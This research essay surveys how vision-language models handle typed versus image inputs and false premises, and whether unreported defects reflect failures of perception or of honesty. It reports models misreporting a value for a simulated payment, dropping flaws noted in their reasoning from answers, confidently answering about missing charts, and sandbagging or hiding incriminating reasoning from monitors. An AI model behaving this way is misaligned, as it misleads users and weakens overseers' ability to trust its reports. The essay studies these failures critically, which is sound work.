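Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7 to 92.7 percent after training, and training on general-knowledge questions closed most of the mathematics gap too. This fits the idea that the models had an ability they weren't using. But the training also gave them practice with images of text, and the researchers acknowledge they haven't isolated the cause. They recommend asking for step-by-step reasoning when the input is an image, but leave testing such prompts to future work.

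### A smaller gap with responses of equal length

In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026), Lau, Nguyen and Low gave models 500 harder mathematics problems, typed or as images, and told them to reason step by step. The accuracies below are percentages, and the lengths are average token counts.

| Model | Typed | Image | Own transcription | Length, typed | Length, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
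| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 37.3 | 44.7 | 707 | 690 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 39.9 | 52.9 | 548 | 519 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 58.3 | 64.8 | 608 | 579 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 70.9 | 76.4 | 949 | 985 |

Responses to images were about as long as responses to typed problems, but accuracy was still an average of 7 points lower on images. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 5 points in this study and 63 in the earlier one. The two studies used different problems, but the contrast suggests that most of the large drop came from the model leaving out its working, and that something else causes a smaller drop.

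That smaller gap persists in newer models. On difficult science questions, Gemma 4 31B fell from 76.1 to 66.0 percent, Qwen3.6-27B from 73.9 to 65.6 percent, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 82.0 to 77.8 percent. On the mathematics problems, all three lost only 2 to 3 points.

Lau and colleagues say the models can read the problem but don't use their full reasoning ability on an image. Part of their evidence is that Qwen3-VL-8B could correctly transcribe 92 percent of the problems it got wrong. This is weak evidence, because it correctly transcribed 97 percent of all the problems and got about a quarter wrong even when they were typed. The recovery after transcription supports their claim better.

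They also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 3,400 problems that it had solved when typed but got wrong when shown as images. Its accuracy on images rose from 70.9 to 82.4 percent, even though its responses became slightly shorter. Training on typed versions of the same problems raised image accuracy to 79.3 percent, so most of the gain came from extra training in mathematics.

Other studies also find that models can read a question correctly and still answer it wrongly. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models 10,000 multiplication problems as text, images and, where possible, audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time in every form, but usually multiplied best from text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports an average gap between typed questions and the same questions shown as images of 15.2 points when the task includes no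 other pictures and 10.5 points when it does.

### How often the answers disagree

A model can be equally accurate on text and images but get different questions right in each form. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the answers directly. They gave 15 models each question as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They counted only questions whose image the model had transcribed perfectly.

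GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 71.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 6.6 percent for the smallest DeepSeek model. The lowest rates are partly due to weak models, since random guesses among four options would match in all three forms about 6 percent of the time. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one form on 8.7 percent of the questions it solved in another.

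Most models did best with typed text, but InternVL3-14B was slightly more accurate with images on three of the four question sets. Telling models to transcribe the image before solving the problem helped some and hurt others.

### Misreporting the same value

*Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) uses matched content to measure honesty instead of accuracy. Four small open models had to tell a client the position of a red circle on a numbered line. Under the payment rule in the prompt, a model would earn the most, in simulated payments, if its report was three units off in a given direction. The model got the true position as a sentence, a drawing, or both.

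Qwen2.5-VL-3B misreported the position by exactly three units in all 120 scenes when given the sentence and in 87 when given the drawing, although it read all 120 drawings correctly when asked a neutral question. Of the other 33 reports, 20 were true and 13 were wrong in some other way. Adding the sentence to the drawing raised the count from 87 to 120, and having the model write down its reading first raised it nearly as high.

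The model followed the incentive less consistently when it hadn't put the value into words, but the drawing didn't make it reliably honest. Similarly, a model might be more likely to check a false premise such as "magazine" against the picture if it first wrote down what the picture showed, but this experiment contained no false premise.

### A false premise typed or shown as an image

The closest existing test uses POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, either typed the question or printed it in a white strip below the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 80.2 to 84.3 percent when the question was in the image. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP fell to about 55 percent because they answered yes 99 percent of the time.

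If half the questions were about present objects, Qwen's accuracy and share of yes answers imply that it recognized about 62 percent of those objects when the questions were typed and 72 percent when they were printed. It also wrongly said yes to more of the absent objects, about 4 percent instead of 2, so its gain didn't come from rejecting them. POPE's questions also contain no false premise for a model to reject.

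A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that gives a model the same false premise both as typed text and as an image. It is therefore unknown whether models notice a false premise less often when it is shown as an image.

### What shorter reasoning would predict

If images do shorten reasoning, how this affects a model's ability to notice flaws probably depends on the type of flaw. In ISEval's flawed mathematics questions, models noticed wrong calculations most often, and a model that skips the working would be less likely to find them. A very short reply also leaves little room for an objection, and telling a model to answer directly greatly increased mirages.

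Leading questions could show the opposite effect. In PVFH-Bench, reasoning made models more likely to accept that a newspaper was a magazine, so a shorter response to a question shown as an image might contain fewer such errors. This comparison is loose because PVFH-Bench tested models with a separate reasoning mode on and off, while Sun and colleagues measured response length.

Closing the accuracy gap between typed and image inputs might not help models notice flaws. Sun and colleagues trained on correct solutions to ordinary problems, so their model got no practice in pointing out flaws. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model only on questions paired with the right picture, its mirage rate more than doubled.

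### An experiment that would settle it

A matched experiment needs four versions of each item. The item contains either a true or a false sentence, and it is either typed or shown as an image. For example, a word problem could say that a garden is 12 meters long and later give the length as 14 meters (false) or 12 meters (true). The problem itself contains everything needed to notice the contradiction, so the typed and image versions differ only in form.

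A second set could use photographs. The sentence "The person has a magazine on their lap" would appear either as typed text or printed in a strip below the photograph, and the strip would be left blank in the typed version. This is closer to ordinary use but less controlled, because the model has to compare text with an image in the typed version, while everything is in the image in the printed version. A model might also mistake the printed sentence for part of the photograph, so the prompt should identify the sentence as the user's in both versions.

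The typed and image versions must use the same prompt and answer format. In *DRScaffold* (2026), telling a model that "None" was an acceptable answer raised its accuracy on false-premise questions from 9.0 to 76.3 percent, but its answer and reasoning were both correct only 21.2 percent of the time. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which used sound and flawed problems about beams, rewording the rule for when to decline made a model reject more of the flawed problems without rejecting any sound ones.

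With *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the effect of the form is

(*d*<sub>typed</sub> − *f*<sub>typed</sub>) − (*d*<sub>image</sub> − *f*<sub>image</sub>).

Suppose a model objects to 60 percent of the false sentences and 20 percent of the true ones when they are typed, and to 45 percent and 5 percent when they are shown as images. The gap is 40 points in both cases, so the effect is zero. The model objects less often to sentences in images, but it is no worse at telling false ones from true ones. Without the true sentences, the 15-point drop in objections to false sentences would look like a failure to notice that they are false.

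The experimenters should also have the model transcribe every image in a separate run, so they can exclude sentences it can't read. To test the role of reasoning, they could run each version three times, asking for only the answer, asking for step-by-step work, and asking for neither, and record the length of each response. If shorter reasoning causes the difference between typed text and images, that difference should shrink when the responses are equally long.

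The test needn't be large. Suppose a model catches 15 percent of the false sentences only when they are typed and another 5 percent only when they are shown as images. About 155 false sentences, each tested in both forms, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in detection rates at the 5 percent significance level. Comparing false alarms as well would take more items.

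## Whether a missed premise is a failure of sight or of honesty

When Qwen3.5-Plus gave the position of a magazine in a photograph that showed only a newspaper, it may have mistaken the newspaper for a magazine, or it may have recognized the newspaper and answered anyway. The user gets the same reply either way, but better vision would prevent only the first error.

### Three ways to miss a premise

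A defect can go unreported because it is:

- **Unnoticed:** the model never registers the defect. For example, it takes the newspaper for a magazine.
- **Unused:** the model's activations contain information about the defect, but the model neither mentions it in its reasoning nor acts on it in its answer.
- **Dropped:** the model writes about the defect in its reasoning and leaves it out of the answer, as when Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that there was no license plate and then gave the plate's position.

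Each calls for different evidence, and each kind of evidence can mislead.

| Failure | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | The model also misses the defect when asked about it directly, and probes find no sign of it in the activations | The probe may be too simple, or the direct question may be hard for some other reason |
| Unused | A probe finds the defect in activations recorded while the model answers, and changing those activations changes the answer | Without the second step, the probe may have found information that the model never uses |
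| Dropped | The reasoning mentions the defect and the answer doesn't | The model may have raised a doubt and then rejected it |

Asking a model directly about a defect is the easiest test, but it can't show whether the model originally missed the defect or detected it and didn't use it. GPT-4o usually recognized that an object was missing when asked directly, but the question itself may have prompted it to check. The classifier that detected a missing dog from a model's processing of the word "dog" is better evidence that a model can detect a defect without using it, because the classifier relied on data from before the model had written anything.

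Whether these three failures are dishonest depends on the standard. Grounded honesty means claiming to have seen or read only what the input supports, and saying so when the input doesn't support the question. All three failures break that standard, whatever happened inside the model. Ahmed and colleagues describe honesty in its narrowest sense as reporting only what was observed. They say this matters in practice because the person or program checking a radiology report or an invoice field often hasn't seen what the model was given. Such checks take little effort only if the output shows that evidence was missing.

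OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, defines deception more narrowly, as when the response "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". Dropping a defect clearly qualifies, but misidentifying a newspaper doesn't, since the answer matches the reasoning. Unused defects are harder to classify, because it isn't obvious that a pattern in the activations counts as reasoning.

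### Tests that score only the answer

Zhu, Duan and colleagues presented *MoHoBench* (2025) as a test of honesty. Its visual questions can't be answered from the picture, and most of the 28 models they tested often failed to decline. According to Li and colleagues, it has four categories of question and evaluates only refusals. A refusal rate measures how often the user would get a warning, but not whether the models that answered had noticed anything wrong, so it measures grounded honesty at most.

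OpenAI's missing-image test has a similar limit, but it does rule out misreading as an explanation. OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, so a model that gives a confident answer can't have misread the chart.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, including questions about an image that wasn't available, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. On the chart questions, 87 percent of the older o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

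The improvement looks narrower on other tests. On AbstentionBench, a collection of underspecified and unanswerable questions, the share of cases where the model correctly abstained rose only from 44 to 53 percent. GPT-5 also produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on Phantom-0, whose questions also came without images. Phantom-0 used different questions and scoring, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5 learned to decline in situations like those in its training more than it learned to check for an image.

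Four months later, the results were much worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives separate rates, in percent, for prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and for prompts with lenient ones.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

OpenAI attributes the change to GPT-5.2 putting the instructions ahead of abstaining when the two conflicted. This explains much of the change but not all of it. Even with lenient rules, GPT-5.2 answered 20 points more often than GPT-5.1, and the strict rules made no difference to GPT-5.1.

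If the strict and lenient versions used the same questions, GPT-5.2 was able to decline at least a third of them and answered only because the prompt demanded it. Those defects would then be unused or dropped. The figures don't show which, because OpenAI describes the measure in this card as whether the model attempts an answer. By OpenAI's own definition, a model that never registered the missing chart would be mistaken rather than deceptive. One could fairly reply that "the value is 40" implies the model read a chart when it didn't, but the test would then measure what the answer implies rather than a mismatch between reasoning and answer.

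The change in wording also means that the rise from 9 percent for GPT-5 to 34 percent for GPT-5.1 may not mean the newer model is worse. The earlier card counts responses that a grader classified as deceptive, and OpenAI didn't rerun GPT-5 for the later card.

OpenAI moved away from this test in later system cards. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimate deception using prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The section on deceiving users in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a coding test and a test with a disabled search tool, but none with a missing image. On the search test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is indirect evidence that GPT-6 Astra may also be more honest about missing images.

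This failure is hard to detect in ordinary traffic. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the deception rate in production traffic fell from 7.7 to 1.6 percent while the missing-image rate rose. If one conversation in a thousand lacks an image that the user meant to attach, a rise in the failure rate from 34 to 89 percent in those conversations would add about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, which is too little to notice.

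### Flaws noted in the reasoning and left out of the answer

To find flaws that a model notices but leaves out of its answer, one has to read its reasoning. Li and colleagues scored the reasoning and the answer separately for five of the 14 models in *MMPCBench*. On average, the models noted 47 percent of the flaws when reasoning and 28 percent when answering. Their answers left out 46 percent of the flaws they had noted in their reasoning.

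The last column of the table is calculated from the other three. If a model notes a share *r* of all flaws in its reasoning, states a share *a* in its answers, and drops a share *δ* of those it noted, then the share of unreported flaws that it had noted is

*rδ* / (1 − *a*).

All figures are percentages.

| Model | Noted in reasoning | Stated in answer | Dropped, of those noted | Noted in reasoning, of those unreported |
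|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51 | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 51 | 37 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47 | 32 | 37 | 26 |
| GLM-4.6V | 42 | 16 | 63 | 32 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44 | 15 | 68 | 35 |

The models differ much less in the flaws they note than in the flaws they report to the user. Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision noted nearly as many flaws as Gemini-3-Flash but reported fewer than half as many. Most of the difference between their answers therefore comes from whether they report the flaws they note, and a user who compared only the answers would wrongly conclude that Gemini-3-Flash is far better at spotting flawed questions.

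Li and colleagues call this gap a central bottleneck, which seems right for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision and GLM-4.6V. But the last column suggests that it's the smaller part of the problem for every model, because only 24 to 35 percent of the unreported flaws appeared in the reasoning. Even a model that reported every flaw it noted in its reasoning would still miss about half the flaws in this test.

The 46 percent probably overstates how often the models concealed a flaw they had noticed. Silent corrections score as misses, so a model that reasons "this is a newspaper, not a magazine" and then gives the newspaper's position would count as having noticed the flaw and left it out. A judge might also count a flaw as noticed when the reasoning considers whether a number is a typo and decides that it isn't. Some cases are clear, however, such as one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning identified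 a contradiction between the text and the image, but its answer ignored it.

When a model did report a flaw in both places, the answer's explanation was slightly worse, by an average of 0.2 on the two-point scale. Most of the loss came from flaws the answer omitted entirely.

### More reasoning and fewer dropped flaws

Li and colleagues also varied Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on 120 flawed inputs, ten for each of the twelve kinds of flaw. They ran each effort setting with three limits on output length and averaged the resulting percentages.

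| Reasoning effort | Noted in reasoning | Stated in answer | Dropped, of those noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.7 | 39.3 | 27.0 |
| Medium | 53.0 | 41.3 | 25.7 |
| High | 53.7 | 46.7 | 19.0 |

With more effort, the model noted more flaws and dropped fewer of them, though the counts are small. It dropped about 15 of the 57 flaws it noted at low effort and about 12 of 64 at high effort. At high effort, raising the output length limit had no consistent effect on the share of flaws the model stated in its answer, which was 48, 45 and 47 percent.

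This result doesn't really conflict with PVFH-Bench, where reasoning made models more likely to accept the magazine, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at every setting here. It would be useful to repeat the effort test on GLM-4.6V or Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision, which have far more room to improve.

### Does the reasoning show what a model believes?

All of this assumes that the written reasoning records what the model had worked out. But the model generates that reasoning as text, and it may not match the computation behind the answer.

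In an April 2026 addition to the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reported mismatches in both directions between what the model wrote about using hints and how the hints affected its answers. In tests of deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote that it shouldn't use a hint but was still more likely to choose a wrong answer. In tests involving remembered information, it often wrote as if it were using a hint when the grader found no effect on the answer. OpenAI suspects that the grader missed some subtle effects, but it couldn't rule out that the model overstated its use of the hint.

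*MMPCBench* shows a smaller sign of the same thing. Its published rates imply that models mention about 2 percent of all flaws in the answer but not in the reasoning before it. Some of these cases may be judging errors, but a flaw's absence from the reasoning clearly doesn't prove that the model failed to notice it.

Reasoning that clearly states a premise is false is stronger evidence of a failure of honesty than reasoning that doesn't mention it, because the model has its reasoning as input when it writes the answer. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that it was confident there was no license plate, then gave the plate's position in its answer. Its failure to say the plate was absent therefore wasn't due to a lack of information. That is enough to count as a failure of grounded honesty, even if one doubts that language models have beliefs.

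This kind of evidence may be getting less reliable. GPT-5.4 had very little control over its reasoning text. When OpenAI told it to follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3 percent of 10,000-character traces. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If a future model shows a smaller gap between its reasoning and its answers, either its answers could have become more complete or its reasoning less revealing, and the *MMPCBench* method can't show which.

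### Looking for mirages in the activations

Activations avoid that problem because a model doesn't write them for a reader. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to detect mirages in models that had received an image. A mirage is hard even to define in that case, because an answer about an X-ray looks the same whether or not the model used the X-ray.

The researchers labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words after they removed the image, and non-mirage-like if the model then wrote that it couldn't answer. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question four times and kept the questions where the label changed between versions. This gave them pairs of responses with opposite labels about the same image and nearly the same question, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing the topic.

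Simple linear probes then predicted the label with 72.2 percent accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the responses reached 64.9 and 52.2 percent. The activations therefore add 7 to 9 points, which is some signal but too little for a mirage detector.

A second kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image. It reached 91.8 percent for Ovis and 77.4 percent for Qwen. Part of this success may come from how the label is defined, because the label also depends on how much the response changes without the image.

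These scores are less impressive than they look. The label depends on how much the response changes when the image is removed, so the label's definition may account for part of the success.

The paper describes two kinds of mirage, one from a false internal image and one from the wording alone, and this distinction matters more for honesty. A model that describes an X-ray it has in effect imagined is closer to making a sincere mistake, but if it works out the answer from the wording and presents it as a reading of the X-ray, it is misstating how it got the answer.

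The argument for the false internal image is indirect. An AI annotator judged that 98 percent of the radiology questions with mirage-like responses couldn't be answered without the picture. For Ovis, compared with a bare "What is the answer?", the question text lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.41 on the radiology questions but raised it by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. Mirages were also easier to detect on the radiology questions. The researchers infer that the text was too uninformative to explain those mirages, so the model must have supplied its own visual content.

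But nobody has recovered an imagined X-ray from the activations, and a model can guess from uninformative text. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two kinds as a hypothesis and their findings as correlational. They didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. That test would distinguish an unused defect from information that is merely present.

### What the developers ask of their models

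In the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models not to mislead users, whether by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asked Claude not to create false impressions, even through technically true statements, and to share relevant information by default. Anthropic also wanted Claude's answers to follow from its reasoning and reflect the real grounds for them.

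A model that notices a defect in the prompt but leaves it out of the answer breaks both sets of rules if the defect matters to the user. For example, if its reasoning contains "there is no image" and it still answers with a diagnosis, it has withheld something that would change the user's mind about the diagnosis. If the model never noticed the defect, it hasn't broken a rule against deliberate withholding, but its answer still gives a false impression.

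The rules are harder to apply when the user has restricted the format. A program that asks for only an integer may crash if it receives a sentence about a missing chart. If the model makes up an integer instead, the program may record it, which is worse if nobody checks. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI lists open trade-offs in alignment, including how strictly to put instruction following above other considerations. Developers can often avoid the conflict by adding a value to the format that means "no image received."

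### Repairing the question without saying so

One could reasonably object that not all of this is a matter of honesty. Someone who asks whether the magazine is in the upper or lower half of the photograph obviously means the paper on the person's lap, so "the lower half" tells them what they wanted to know. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point in 1966 about a man at a party holding a martini glass full of water. A guest who asks "Who is the man drinking a martini?" has still picked out that man, and it would be unhelpful to reply that there is no such person.

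David Lewis's 1979 paper "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" supports the objection in a different way. Lewis compared a conversation to a game whose running score includes what the speakers currently take for granted. If someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet on the score, the presupposition normally joins the score at once, a process Lewis called accommodation. On this view, a model that goes along with "magazine" is doing what a normal, cooperative speaker does.

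In Lewis's account, however, a presupposition joins the conversational score only if the other speakers let it pass. Anyone can block it by objecting, for instance that France has three kings. A model that says nothing therefore helps to establish the magazine as something both sides accept, and the user may go on to ask for the magazine's title or mention it in a report. A model with the photograph in its input has more reason to object than a hearer with no evidence either way.

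Donnellan's case also assumes that the hearer knows which man the guest means and that the glass holds water. A user can't check whether a model has likewise recognized both the object and the mistake. A model would write "The magazine is in the lower half" if it had detected the user's mistake and answered without correcting it, but also if it had mistaken the newspaper for a magazine. Stating the correction removes the doubt in a few words: "The newspaper is in the lower half. I don't see a magazine."

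The objection doesn't cover every case. A model can repair a question only if the picture contains something the user could have meant. When a PVFH-Bench question is about a television and the photograph contains nothing like one, or when a user asks about a scan that never arrived, the model can't repair the question, and an answer is made up.

*MMPCBench* allows a model to repair a false premise as long as it does so openly. The model earns full marks for its remedy if it states an assumption and then answers correctly on that basis. The three AI judges gave such corrections average scores between 1.28 and 1.79 out of 2, compared with 1.90 to 1.99 for requests for clarification. The lower scores make some sense, since a model that corrects the premise instead of asking can be wrong about what the user meant.

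Not every slip is worth mentioning. Placing the gray bicycle on the wrong side hardly affects an answer about its handlebars, but mistaking which side of a car is dented could matter a great deal in an insurance claim. A model usually has no information about how its answer will be used, which is a reason to mention the slip briefly and still answer the question.
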